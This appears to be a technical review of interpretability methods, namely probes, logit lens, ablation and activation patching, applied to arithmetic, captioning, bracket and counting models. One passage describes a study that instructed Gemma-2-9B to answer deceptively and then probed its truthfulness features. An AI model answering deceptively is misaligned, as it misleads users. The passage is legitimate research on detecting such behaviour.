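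In the MLP network, R² rose after the first nonlinear step and then improved gradually from layer to layer. The hidden state and training data were the same as for the transformer, so the transformer's sharp onset reflects its architecture as well as the problem. Inserting a division by length into the MLP network reproduced only part of the transformer's pattern. A smooth curve may mean that a network spreads the work over several layers, in which case no single layer computes the state.

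Huang and Wang also removed the probe's direction at different stages of the transformer and then ran the rest of the network. Removing it right after the division made h much less readable at all later stages, though readability partly recovered in the MLP block. Later removals had weaker effects. This supports the view that later probes read what the division computed. However, the experiment measured how readable h was, not how good the forecasts were.

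When Huang and Wang trained the transformer on squared error, a noisier objective, its final layer contained more linearly readable information about volatility than its output layer used. The probe predicted h from the final layer's activations with an R² of 0.88, but the weighted sum that the output layer computes from the same activations reached only 0.75. With cycles of 30 steps, replacing the output layer with one based on the probe reduced the median absolute forecast error from 0.873 to 0.836.

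## Layer sweeps in large language and vision models

A large pretrained model learns its hidden states during training, so researchers have to guess which quantities they represent. Guessing is easier for addition, because the digits of the two numbers, the carries and the digits of the sum are obvious candidates, and a short program can label all of them. Four recent studies looked for these quantities layer by layer. They used different probes, targets and criteria, and their answers range from layer 19 of 32 to no particular layer.

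### Four probes for the same digit

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained four kinds of probe on the same activations. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small 26-layer language model from Google, sums of two three-digit numbers that total less than 1,000, such as 327 + 471. They recorded the residual stream at the equals sign, from which the model predicts the first digit of its answer. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the target was the hundreds digit of the sum.

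The model gets about 99% of these sums right. Sun and colleagues wanted to study its mistakes, so they picked 800 problems of which it had got about half wrong, spread evenly over the output digits 2 to 9. They trained on 560 and tested on 240. At every layer they fitted:

- a linear regression, with the result rounded to a whole number
- a logistic probe, which is a linear classifier with one weight vector per digit
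- a circular probe, which takes two weighted sums as the coordinates of a point and converts the point's angle into a digit, at 36 degrees per digit
- an MLP probe with 512 hidden units and one score per digit

The regression's accuracy was low at every layer. The other three probes predicted the digit the model was about to write, with accuracy that improved with depth and levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five layers. When Sun and colleagues trained these probes to predict the correct digit instead, their accuracy again passed 90%, even though the model answered about half of the problems incorrectly.

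In Gemma's last layers, the MLP probe did much better than the linear regression, but the logistic probe, which is also linear, did as well as the MLP. The regression failed because it had to express the digit as a single number. Without the logistic probe, the large probe gap could have suggested that Gemma encodes the digit nonlinearly.

The layout of the activations explains much of this. At layer 25, the digits are arranged around a circle in the directions of greatest variation. Suppose the digits 2 to 9 occupied eight of ten evenly spaced positions, in order, on a perfect circle. The best weighted sum would then predict about 7.8 for both a 7 and a 9, and it would round to the right digit for only four of the eight. A logistic probe avoids this problem because it can give each digit a weight vector that points to that digit's place on the circle. The real regression also had to fit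 weights for 2,304 activations from 560 examples, and any error larger than a half rounds to the wrong digit.

Sun and colleagues found the same ranking when they tested probes on sums inside free-form reasoning. At its best layer, the regression predicted the model's digit 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the logistic probe, 85% for the MLP and 66% for the circular probe. A linear probe's failure is therefore an incomplete result unless the reader knows whether the probe was a regression or a classifier.

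### Was the MLP probe doing the addition?

An MLP probe that can read the two numbers might add them itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes to read the individual digits of the two numbers at layer 5, still at the equals sign. Accuracy ranged from 88% for the first number's tens digit to 100% for the second number's ones digit, but the MLP probe for the sum did well only many layers later. They argue that if the probe could add, it would have succeeded as soon as the numbers were readable.

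The argument holds for this probe, which evidently could not add the numbers at layer 5, but not for MLP probes in general. The probe had about 1.2 million weights and 560 training examples. To get the sum's hundreds digit from the two numbers, it would have had to find six digits among 2,304 activations, add the two hundreds digits and work out whether the lower digits produce a carry. There are 36 possible pairs of hundreds digits, so each pair appeared about 15 times on average, sometimes with a carry and sometimes without. That is very little data for learning addition, and a probe trained on 100 times as much might succeed at layer 5.

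Sun and colleagues could have tried this, since they had already run the model on nearly 320,000 problems to count its errors. A test that needs less compute would be to train the same MLP directly on the six digits, without the language model. If it still can't learn addition from 560 examples, we can't conclude anything about layer 5 from its failure there.

The MLP and logistic curves may also be so similar because the training set was too small for the MLP to benefit from its extra power. The MLP curve doesn't rise early as it did in the calculator example, although the digits are present by layer 5.

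The late layers probably do contain the hundreds digit in some form, and the failed regression is evidence for this. For sums below 1,000, the hundreds digit is the total minus 50, divided by 100 and rounded. A regression that could read both values accurately would therefore have succeeded by adding them itself. The logistic probe could use the same weighted sum with a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring digits. Since the regression failed at every layer, the logistic probe probably didn't reach 92% this way. Sun and colleagues are more cautious, and suspect that their probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

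### Four studies of addition, four criteria

*Addition in Four Movements* swept Llama-3-8B, using its criterion of accuracy at or near 100%. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) swept Qwen3-4B with only MLP probes and looked for a jump in probe performance. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) swept Olmo-3-7B with linear classifiers and compared their accuracy with that of always guessing the most common class.

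| Study | Layers | Probe | Target | Where accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 26 | Logistic, circular, MLP | Hundreds digit | Gradually, about 92% in the last 4–5 layers |
| *Addition in Four Movements* | 32 | Linear classifier | Carries | Near 100% by layer 19 |
| | | | Sum, within a block of ten | Near 100% from layer 19 |
| | | | Each digit of the sum | Levels off after layer 28 |
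| Wen and colleagues | 36 | MLP | Column sum, result digit | Jump at layer 24 |
| Dalton | 32 | Linear classifier | Carries | Nowhere, about 71–74% on average |
| | | | Result digit | Nowhere, below the baseline |

The same results can lead to different conclusions under different criteria. If Sun and colleagues had required an accuracy near 100%, they would have had to conclude that Gemma never represents the hundreds digit.

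### Carries a linear probe can work out

The carry results for Llama are weaker evidence than an accuracy near 100% suggests. A sum carries into the hundreds place when the last two digits of each number add up to at least 100, as in 158 + 267. The carry depends only on whether a weighted sum of the digits reaches a threshold, so a linear classifier can compute it from readable digits, just as it could compute an AND from raw bits. Layer 19 may be where the digits become cleanly readable at the last token of the prompt, rather than where the model computes the carry. Probes for the digits of the two numbers could distinguish these explanations, but *Addition in Four Movements* doesn't report any.

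The last digit of a sum is a better target. If both numbers end in 0 or 5, the sum ends in 5 when exactly one of them does, which is an XOR, so no linear classifier can compute the last digit by adding separate contributions from the two final digits.

The experiment on sums, however, tested the last digit only within narrow blocks, such as 500 to 509. The researchers trained the probe to predict the exact sum within a block. The ten sums in that block differ only in the last digit, which equals the total minus 500, so the task is again linear in principle. The probe would have to decode the digits extremely accurately, since an error of 0.01 in a hundreds digit shifts the total by 1.

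This could explain why the sum seems to be readable at layer 19, while probe accuracy for its separate digits, including the last one, levels off only after layer 28. The researchers conclude that the model first computes the sum and later turns it into digits. However, the digit probes had to work for all three-digit sums, where the shortcut fails. They also had only 1,000 problems, compared with 4,000 for each block of sums. The nine-layer difference may come from the two datasets rather than from two stages of computation.

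Another weakness of the blocks is that a random split will often put a pair such as 250 + 253 in the training set and its reverse, 253 + 250, in the test set. Only 504 ordered pairs of non-negative whole numbers add up to 503, and the dataset has 400 examples for each sum. The probes were near the baseline in the first eight layers, so this overlap can't produce a high score by itself, but it could raise the score once the model's activations identify the pair.

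The study also applied the model's own output layer to the residual stream at each depth, a technique called the logit lens. This shows which token the model would output if it skipped the remaining layers. The correct sum first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. So for some problems, the output layer picked the right answer several layers before the digit probes levelled off.

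### A jump in an MLP curve

Wen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and trained MLP probes on the activations from which it wrote each digit of the answer. The probes' targets included the correct digit, the incoming carry and the raw sum, which is the last digit of the column's total before any carry is added. The 8,000 training problems each had at least ten answer digits, so every probe had about 80,000 training examples.

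The probes for the raw sum and the answer digit stayed close to chance through the early and middle layers, then improved abruptly at layer 24. The carry probe's accuracy fluctuated more before it peaked at about the same depth. Wen and colleagues take this to mean that the model computes the column sum and the carry at the same time.

The jump may have a simpler cause. The raw sum depends on only three digits, and an MLP probe with 80,000 training examples should easily learn to add them if it can read them. Its failure before layer 24 suggests that the column's digits had not yet reached the position where the model writes its answer, or had arrived only in a form that is hard to read. Probes on the separate blocks support this, since results improved most sharply for the attention blocks' outputs and the MLP blocks mostly lagged behind. Layer 24 could be where the digits arrive, where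 the model adds them, or both. Probes for the three digits would help distinguish these possibilities.

Wen and colleagues did not sweep linear probes across layers, so we can't compute the probe gap at layer 24. They fit linear probes at the final layer for the fifth digit of the answer. Four quantities were linearly decodable there, with logistic regression predicting the model's own digit with 98.8% accuracy, the raw sum with 98.6%, the carry with 96.8% and the correct digit with 94.9%.

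To analyze the model's errors, they define a carry potential, the amount the lower columns add to a column before rounding down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens and ones contribute 1.51 to the hundreds column, so the carry is 1. Qwen's mistakes cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. If Gemma 2 makes mistakes for the same reason, many of the wrong answers in Sun and colleagues' sample belong to sums just above or below a multiple of 100, which are the hardest cases for a regression that rounds.

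### A curve with no onset

Dalton found no rise at all. The study used sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers and asked Olmo to reason step by step before answering. For every column and layer, Dalton trained separate linear classifiers to predict the incoming carry, the outgoing carry and the digit of the result. One version of the model had been through supervised training only, and the other also through preference training and reinforcement learning. Averaged over the layers, these were the accuracies at the end of the prompt, in percent:

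| Target | Most common class | Supervised training only | All training stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry | 57.3 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| Outgoing carry | 54.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Result digit | 25.2 | 22.8 | 22.7 |

Even at the worst layer, the carry probes beat guessing the most common class by at least about eight percentage points. Since accuracy is much the same in the first layer as in later ones, the probes may be using something that is easy to copy from the prompt. The accuracy of the same classifier on the digits of the problem would be a stronger baseline than guessing the most common class.

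Carry probes did much better on Llama than on Olmo, and the prompts probably explain more of the gap than the training sets do. Both sweeps probed the last token of the prompt. Llama had to write the sum immediately after that token, while Olmo was about to write out its reasoning and could work out the carries there, so it had little need to compute them by the end of the prompt. The training sets also differed, since Dalton had only 192 training problems for one version of Olmo and 125 for the other, which often failed to finish its reasoning.

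Dalton also probed the tokens of the written answer. A token that contains the answer digit reveals the label for that digit, so Dalton left out the result-digit probes at those positions. Dalton kept the carry probes because the visible digit is not their label. The incoming carry can still be worked out from the visible digit and the two digits being added. For example, if 5 and 2 give 8, there was a carry. The probes made little use of this, and their accuracy for the incoming carry was 63% to 67%, lower than at the end of the prompt. This is unsurprising, because the probes were linear and working out the carry requires combining the three digits nonlinearly.

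### A probe gap that word counts can explain

The addition studies rarely report different curves for linear and MLP probes. Garg and Shani (2026) do report a gap in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, and it is easy to misread. They studied the text half of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Each caption described an image in up to five short sentences, and an edit replaced one spatial relation, such as *on* with *beneath*. They trained probes on the original captions to classify the relation as one of 16 types, then tested them on the edited captions. The probes' input was the vector at the end-of-text marker, which CLIP uses to represent the whole caption.

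The score is how often the probe predicts the new relation, minus the 1/16 expected by chance, so it can't exceed 0.938. As a baseline, Garg and Shani gave the same probes only the caption's word counts.

| Input to the probe | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | −0.001 | 0.020 |
| Layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| Layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| Layer 6 | 0.107 | 0.165 |
| Layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
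| Layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Layer 12 | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |

At layer 2, the MLP probe recovers roughly what it could have learned from a list of the words. The same MLP scores 0.218 on word counts (last row), which contain no information about how the words fit together. Without that comparison, the MLP probe's score at layer 2, almost five times as high as the linear probe's, would suggest that the layer encodes spatial relations nonlinearly. The rise from layer 0 to layer 2 also fits the word-list explanation, since the end-of-text marker starts out with no information about the words and attention then brings it in.

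In the later layers the gap closes because the MLP probe gets worse, whereas in the calculator it closed because the linear probe caught up. A shrinking gap is therefore evidence of a computation only if the linear probe improves. Garg and Shani conclude that the caption's vector loses the relation with depth rather than encoding it nonlinearly.

The MLP probe is a poor upper bound in this experiment. On word counts the probe gap is negative, which suggests that the MLP overfitted or trained badly on its roughly 1,200 captions. A larger training set could raise the MLP scores in the later layers as well. Still, both probes scored below 0.359 at every layer, and a linear probe gets that score from the words alone.

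For colour, by contrast, both probes scored low up to layer 10 and then rose together, reaching 0.292 for the linear probe and 0.319 for the MLP at layer 12, against a floor of 0.359. Since the MLP improves no earlier than the linear probe, the information about colour may not reach the end-of-text marker until after layer 10.

The probe's position mattered far more than its type. At the tokens of the spatial word itself, a linear probe scored about 0.93 in the last layer, almost the maximum. Garg and Shani rightly treat this as evidence that the word is identifiable there, not that CLIP understands the relation. Part of the loss at the end-of-text marker also comes from encoding five sentences in one vector. With only the edited sentence as input, the linear probe scored 0.487 there, about half its score on word counts.

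In one test, they swapped the two objects in each caption, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", and trained a linear probe to tell the original captions from the swapped ones. Both versions contain the same words, so word counts alone give exactly 50% accuracy. The probe reached 57.4% in the last layer and at most 60.2% in any layer. Even these results may overstate how well CLIP tracks word order, because the original order is usually more plausible.

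### Answers the output layer cannot read

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used an MLP probe to follow up a negative result. The study concerns function vectors, directions that make a language model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to its activations. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, the function vector worked but the logit lens failed at every layer, meaning that the right answer was among the ten highest-ranked tokens for at most 10% of the examples.

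The logit lens has no trained weights, so it can miss information stored in a form the output layer doesn't use. Nadaf first rescaled and shifted each layer's activations before applying the output layer, which helped in only one of the ten cases. An MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units then succeeded in five of them.

When Gemma-2-9B had to name a word's first letter, the correct letter was in the logit lens's top ten for at most 8.1% of words, while the MLP probe reached 91.2% at layer 38 of 42. The activations contained the information, but the logit lens mostly failed to show it.

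Nadaf also compared each probe with a control that used the same activations but shuffled answers, and counted a result only if selectivity was at least 0.05. The first-letter result passed easily, since its control scored 34.6%. The requirement removed six false positives, one for each model, all on the task of naming an object's usual colour. The MLP probes scored 82% to 88% on this task, but the controls scored 88% to 99%, because there are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them, whatever the object.

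Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, a probe can't score well on these controls by memorising labels, because Nadaf never put the same input in both the training and test sets. The control score measures how well a probe can do by learning which answers are common, so it serves as a baseline for guessing.

The five successes aren't equally convincing. For capitals on one version of Mistral-7B, the best of many layers scored 11.8%, just above the threshold, which is roughly two of the about 18 countries in the test set. Capitals are also an awkward target for this type of probe. They differ between most countries, so the right answer for a held-out country is usually a token that never appeared as an answer in training, and an output layer trained from scratch can hardly learn to predict it. The correct predictions probably come from capitals that share their first token with another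 capital. First letters don't have this problem because the same few letters recur throughout the training set.

The experiment doesn't establish Nadaf's conclusion that the five cases are nonlinearly encoded, because it compares the logit lens with an MLP probe without testing a trained linear probe. Besides being nonlinear, the MLP probe learns its own weights for the task, while the logit lens has to use weights that the model learned for its last layer. A trained linear probe would separate the effects of these two differences. If it also reached about 90% on first letters, the encoding would be linear but in directions that the output layer doesn't use.

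In the other five cases, two on first letters and synonyms and three on colours, the MLP probe found nothing that passed the test either. Guessing alone gets such a high top-ten score on colours that a probe has almost no room to do better, so a failure there is weak evidence that the information is missing.

### A "linear" score from the model's own output layer

The lack of a linear probe also matters in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), which reports what it calls a "probe gap" for every layer. Billa wanted to predict at which layers adding a direction to the activations changes a model's output, so he measured "linear accuracy" with the logit lens, as the share of prompts for which the output layer ranks the right token first. The MLP adds a learned correction to the activations and then passes them through the same output layer. The probe gap is the difference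 between the two accuracies.

These are the results for simple arithmetic, such as "2 + 5 =", in Gemma 2 2B:

| Layer | Output layer alone | With MLP correction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.898 | 0.895 |
| 21 | 0.264 | 0.874 | 0.611 |
| 22 | 0.545 | 0.904 | 0.359 |
| 23 | 0.686 | 0.886 | 0.200 |

The output layer's score doesn't measure linear decodability, so this result may differ from the calculator's even though the two look alike. A score of zero at layer 18 means that the answer doesn't line up with the output layer's weights, but a linear probe with its own weights might still read the answer well. The fall from 0.895 to 0.200 could therefore mark the layers where the model converts an answer it has already computed into the form its output layer uses.

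In Billa's one reported result with a trained linear probe, a logistic regression scored above 93% at every layer, including layers where the logit lens scored zero. That fits the warning, though the score may be less impressive than it sounds. Billa divided the prompts into those with one chosen answer and the rest to find a direction for changing the output. If the logistic regression had to separate these two groups, always guessing "the rest" would have scored between 88% and 99%, depending on the task.

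Billa also compares onset layers, with a threshold of 0.5 for the MLP and 0.1 for the output layer:

| Task | MLP passes 0.5 | Output layer passes 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 1 | 19 | 18 |
| Geography | 7 | 22 | 15 |
| Arithmetic | 11 | 21 | 10 |
| Changing a word | 19 | 18 | −1 |
| Analogies | 20 | 17 | −3 |

For the last two tasks, the answer seems to be decodable with the output layer at an earlier layer than with the MLP. The unequal thresholds are a likelier reason than Billa's suggestion that these answers are naturally aligned with the output layer. If both thresholds were 0.5, the output layer would never pass on analogies, where its accuracy peaks at 0.451, while the MLP would still pass at layer 20. Billa chose the lower threshold for the output layer because chance is close to zero among some 256,000 tokens, so a score of 10% is already well above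 noise. That is a sensible way to detect a weak signal, but it makes the difference between the two onset layers hard to interpret.

The early MLP onsets need the same caution as those in the calculator. After "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the MLP probe predicts *Thursday* from layer 1. It only has to learn which day follows Wednesday, and the training prompts repeat the same few days, months and letters. Billa interprets the 18-layer difference as evidence of nonlinear encoding in the model. The difference could equally arise because the probe has learned the order of the days and predicts the next one 18 layers before the model computes it.

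## Interventions that test whether the model uses what a probe reads

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed its moves, so the model was using something the probe had found. To test other models this way, researchers usually either remove something from the activations (ablation) or copy activations from one run into another (activation patching).

### How ablation and patching work

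Suppose a linear probe reads a number from layer 8 as the weighted sum w·h, where h is the activation vector and w has length 1. To ablate the probe's direction, a researcher runs the model up to layer 8, replaces h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

and lets the remaining layers run. The new vector is zero along w and unchanged in every perpendicular direction, so the old probe now gives the same answer for every input. If the model's accuracy falls, the model seems to need what the researcher removed. Deleting any part of the activations can do damage, so the fall means little without a comparison with random directions.

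Patching needs two inputs with different answers. In the calculator example, these could be 7 × 8 and 7 × 3.

1. Run the model on 7 × 8, the clean input, and save its activations.
2. Run it on 7 × 3, the corrupted input.
3. Run it on 7 × 3 again, but overwrite some of the activations, such as one token position at layer 8, with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves from 21 towards 56.

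A common measure is

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

where each score is the model's logit for the clean answer, meaning its raw score before the softmax.

Ablation and patching both test causal use, one of the four claims inside "the model computes it at layer k". A probe is still needed to test whether the information is present or linearly decodable. Patching can also help show which layer produced the quantity, if the researcher patches the same position just before and just after a block. If the first patch does nothing and the second restores the answer, that block supplied what the position was missing. Ablation at layer 8 can't show that layer 8 produced the quantity, because the residual stream may have carried it since layer 5.

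A patch copies everything that differs between the two runs. In the example, that includes both the digit 8 and the product 56, so a successful patch doesn't show which of them the model used.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) turned ablation into a general check on probes. They reasoned that if a model uses a property, removing that property from its representations should change its predictions. For example, they removed part of speech from BERT's representations, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured how much the predictions changed.

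They removed the information with iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe, ablates the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance.

"Amnesic Probing" found that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the property for its main task. The paper also re-examined an earlier account of BERT's layers, in which the model works through the stages of a traditional language-processing pipeline, and reached a different view of what each layer is useful for. In a layer sweep, probe accuracy can peak at one layer, while the loss in task performance from removing the property peaks at another.

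Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) write in *Decodability is Not Causality* that later work added two requirements for a removal: it must be complete, leaving nothing of the property behind, and selective, leaving everything else alone. In their own experiment, they examined a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Of the 16 features closest to the probe's direction, only 2 were also among the 16 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False".

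Tiwari and colleagues found that removing 16 features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the output flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12% against 8.5%. Some advantage was to be expected, because they had chosen the first group partly for its influence on the output.

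### Depth and matching in bracket sequences

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used probes, ablation and patching on the same small models. They trained transformers to continue strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Each model had two layers, numbered 0 and 1, with one attention head per layer. The brackets came in 20 types, or up to 40 in harder versions of the task. A closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open, called the top of the stack. The models almost always chose the right type, even when the matching bracket was ten or more positions back.

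Depth is the number of brackets open at a given point. A linear regression on the final layer's activations predicted it with a correlation of 0.67, and in the harder versions it reached an R² of 0.71 to 0.89. Ablating the depth directions in those versions did not reduce accuracy.

Attention mattered far more. In layer 1, at least 98% of the attention from a closing position went to the top of the stack. Masking that connection reduced accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for masking a random connection.

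In a patching experiment, Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket and kept the cases in which the model then closed it wrongly. They then restored the original activations for the closing position at one of five points in the network. Recovery rose from zero just before layer 1's attention block to complete just after it.

As they point out, the complete recovery follows from the architecture. No later step brings in information from other positions, so once the vector is restored, the rest of the run must match the clean run. The lack of recovery before that block is the useful evidence, because it shows that layer 0 had not yet brought the bracket's type to the closing position.

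The depth result covers only accuracy in predicting the type of the closing bracket, which requires knowing which bracket is open rather than how many are. Depth matters for other predictions, such as whether the string can end. The result is also limited to the final block, where the probes read the output and the ablation took place after attention had already found the matching bracket.

The probed directions do seem to matter earlier in the network. Layer 1 computes its attention weights from vectors called queries and keys. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probed directions from these vectors, attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They conclude that the directions help compute the attention but are not sufficient for it. They give no random baseline for this test. One would be useful because removing 8 random dimensions from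 the residual stream had reduced accuracy by 0.49.

Another of their checks shows how an ablation can mislead. A linear classifier read the type of the top bracket from the final activations with 100% accuracy, but ablating the classifier's direction did much less damage than masking the attention connection. They take this to mean that the model uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the output layer reads only the residual stream, so the bracket's type must pass through it. The ablation more likely left most of that information in place.

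One training run reached similar accuracy with the specialised attention in layer 0 instead of layer 1, so the task alone does not determine the layer.

### Counting shapes in an image

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025), patching and probing give conflicting results in both directions. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra summary token collects information from the patches, and the model computes its answer from that token.

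One test used an image with shapes A and B and a copy without B. The model answered 2 for the original and 1 for the copy. Replacing the activations at B's position with those from the other image changed the answer only in early layers, where the model still processes each image patch locally.

In the middle layers, copying A's activations from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. Both images contain A, so attention must already have brought information about the rest of the image to A's position. Linear probes could read the total count from such tokens only weakly at this depth. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching the tokens no longer had any effect.

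The order was reversed at the summary token. Linear probes read the count from it with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer in the final layers and not in the middle ones.

The mismatch at the object tokens is smaller than it appears, because each probe had to tell ten counts apart from a single token, after training on 750 images, while the patch only had to raise the answer from 1 to 2. Patching was also imprecise with larger counts. When an image had lost two of its three shapes, patching the remaining one raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The object tokens may therefore hold a rough signal that is enough to change the answer but not to determine the exact count. The signal could also be precise but nonlinear, since Huang and Chang trained no MLP probes.

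The null result for the summary token has a similar explanation. Patching that token leaves the object tokens unchanged, and later attention blocks can write the old count back. Huang and Chang suggest something similar. The count in the summary token may therefore contribute to the answer in a normal run, even though replacing it halfway through doesn't change the answer. The object tokens in the last layer's output can't affect the answer, because no attention block remains to read them.

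### A perfect probe at all 32 layers

The most extreme mismatch between probe accuracy and intervention effect seems to be in Chameleon-7B, a Meta model trained on both text and images. Probe accuracy is 1.000 at every layer, but the intervention effect peaks at layer 5. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model relies on its visual training when it reasons about text alone. They ablated the direction between the model's average text embedding and its average image embedding, one layer at a time.

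They tested the ablation on two kinds of text problem. In one, the model follows a list of steps and turns and says whether they lead back to the start. In the other, it evaluates logical expressions. At layer 5, the ablation reduced accuracy on the navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logical ones by 5.6. The drop in navigation accuracy was about 21 points at layers 6 and 7 and at most 6 points at layers 0 to 4, and there was no drop at layer 20.

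The probe with perfect accuracy had the much easier task of telling navigation problems from logical ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to vocabulary, since navigation problems contain words like *left* and *forward* and logical ones contain *True* and *False*. A word list would have done as well, so the flat curve doesn't show where the model represents space, and the comparison is between reading one quantity and using a different one.

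Zhang and colleagues removed this confound by probing only navigation problems. At layer 5, a linear probe predicted whether the route ended ahead of or behind the start with 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. Whether the route ended far from the start was harder to predict, with 66% accuracy against a 50% baseline. In most of the ten models they tested, probes for the ahead-or-behind target were most accurate at the first layer, before a model could have done much to follow the route. Those probes were probably relying on words in the prompt.

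The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret. A navigation problem has two possible answers, so a model that could no longer use spatial information should score about 50% by guessing. Chameleon scored 42% before the ablation and about 14% after it. It must have started giving systematically wrong answers or, more plausibly, answers that didn't count as either option. Accuracy on logical problems didn't fall, which rules out a general breakdown but not one specific to the navigation prompts.

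In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with the strong effect was a poor readout. A probe given only the position along that direction told the two kinds of problem apart with 54% accuracy, while probes given random directions averaged 82.5%.

### Does ablating a direction remove the information?

An ablation can test whether a model needs some information only if it removes that information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked this by training a new probe on the ablated activations. The networks had four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and included transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models, which carry a running state along the sequence instead of using attention. Each learned one of three tasks:

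- the parity of the bits so far
- the order of three items after a series of rearrangements
- the current depth in a string of brackets

New probes trained after the ablation did as well as the original ones. For bracket depth at layer 0 of the transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation. For parity at layer 3 of Mamba, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained networks, probe accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its starting value. Removing all the directions of a probe with several classes didn't stop new probes from reading the quantity either.

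Jiang gives a two-number example. Suppose the activations store a target y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second copy. If the model also reads the first copy, its accuracy collapses even though y is still in the activations. If the model reads the second copy, its accuracy doesn't change even though it depends on y, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

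Jiang therefore returned to the iterative removal of amnesic probing and compared it with random subspaces of the same size. The activations had 128 dimensions. These are the shares of above-chance accuracy that some of the networks lost when Jiang deleted 32 directions:

| Task and network | Layer | Probe directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth, transformer | 0 | 83% | 4% |
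| Bracket depth, Mamba | 2 | 56% | 3% |
| Parity, transformer | 3 | 52% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 3 | 98% | 0% |
| Rearrangements, transformer | 3 | 49% | 0% |

With up to 100 directions removed, the loss on parity and rearrangements was between 78% and 98% in nine of ten cases. According to the main text, removing a single direction caused a loss of at most 4.9% on these tasks. An appendix gives 19% for parity in Mamba and 32% in the transformer, without explaining the discrepancy, so the difference between removing one direction and removing up to 100 may be smaller than the main text's figures suggest.

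The large losses on parity and rearrangements are also weaker evidence than they seem. The probe's target is the label that the network has to output, and Jiang mostly tested these tasks at layer 3, the last layer, which is followed only by a normalisation step and the output layer. If no linear probe can read the answer there, a linear output layer can hardly read it either, so a large loss is nearly guaranteed. The result for bracket depth at layer 0 is more informative because the three later layers could have compensated for the damage but didn't.

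Removal was also often incomplete. In one recurrent network, an LSTM, a new probe still read parity with 86% accuracy after Jiang removed 100 directions, yet the network lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy. This shows that the network's output layer depended on the removed directions. By Jiang's own argument, it can't show that the network needs the parity information, because that information was still there.

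The opposite happened in one Mamba network trained on parity. After 23 directions were removed from the last layer, a new probe was right only 51.4% of the time, but the network still solved the task. Because this was the last layer, the likely explanation is the normalisation step, which could make a nonlinear code readable, like the division in the simulated market study. Jiang leaves open how to remove a quantity that the network encodes nonlinearly.

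### Linear and MLP accuracies in the same networks

*Refit the Probe* also compares linear and MLP probes at the layers where the target becomes readable. The accuracies are in percent:

| Task and network | Layer | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba | 3 | 99.79 | 99.96 |
| Parity, transformer | 3 | 99.93 | 99.95 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba | 1 | 99.94 | 100.00 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 0 | 99.21 | 99.96 |

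Jiang concludes that the linear probes aren't missing much nonlinear structure at these layers, but they could hardly miss any because their accuracy is already at its ceiling. Comparing the probes at earlier layers would be more informative. On parity, the linear probe's accuracy from layer 0 to layer 3 was about 55%, 70%, 83% and 100% in the transformer, and about 55%, 61%, 73% and 100% in Mamba. An MLP probe that reached 100% at layer 2 would have suggested that the last layer completes the computation, but Jiang doesn't report MLP accuracies for parity at those layers.

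For bracket depth in Mamba, the MLP probe scored 6 points higher than the linear probe at layer 0. The gap was almost zero at layer 1, where the linear probe reached its ceiling. Jiang interprets this to mean that layer 0 encodes depth partly nonlinearly and layer 1 makes the code linear. Alternatively, the network might not finish counting until layer 1, and the MLP probe could have finished the count itself at layer 0.

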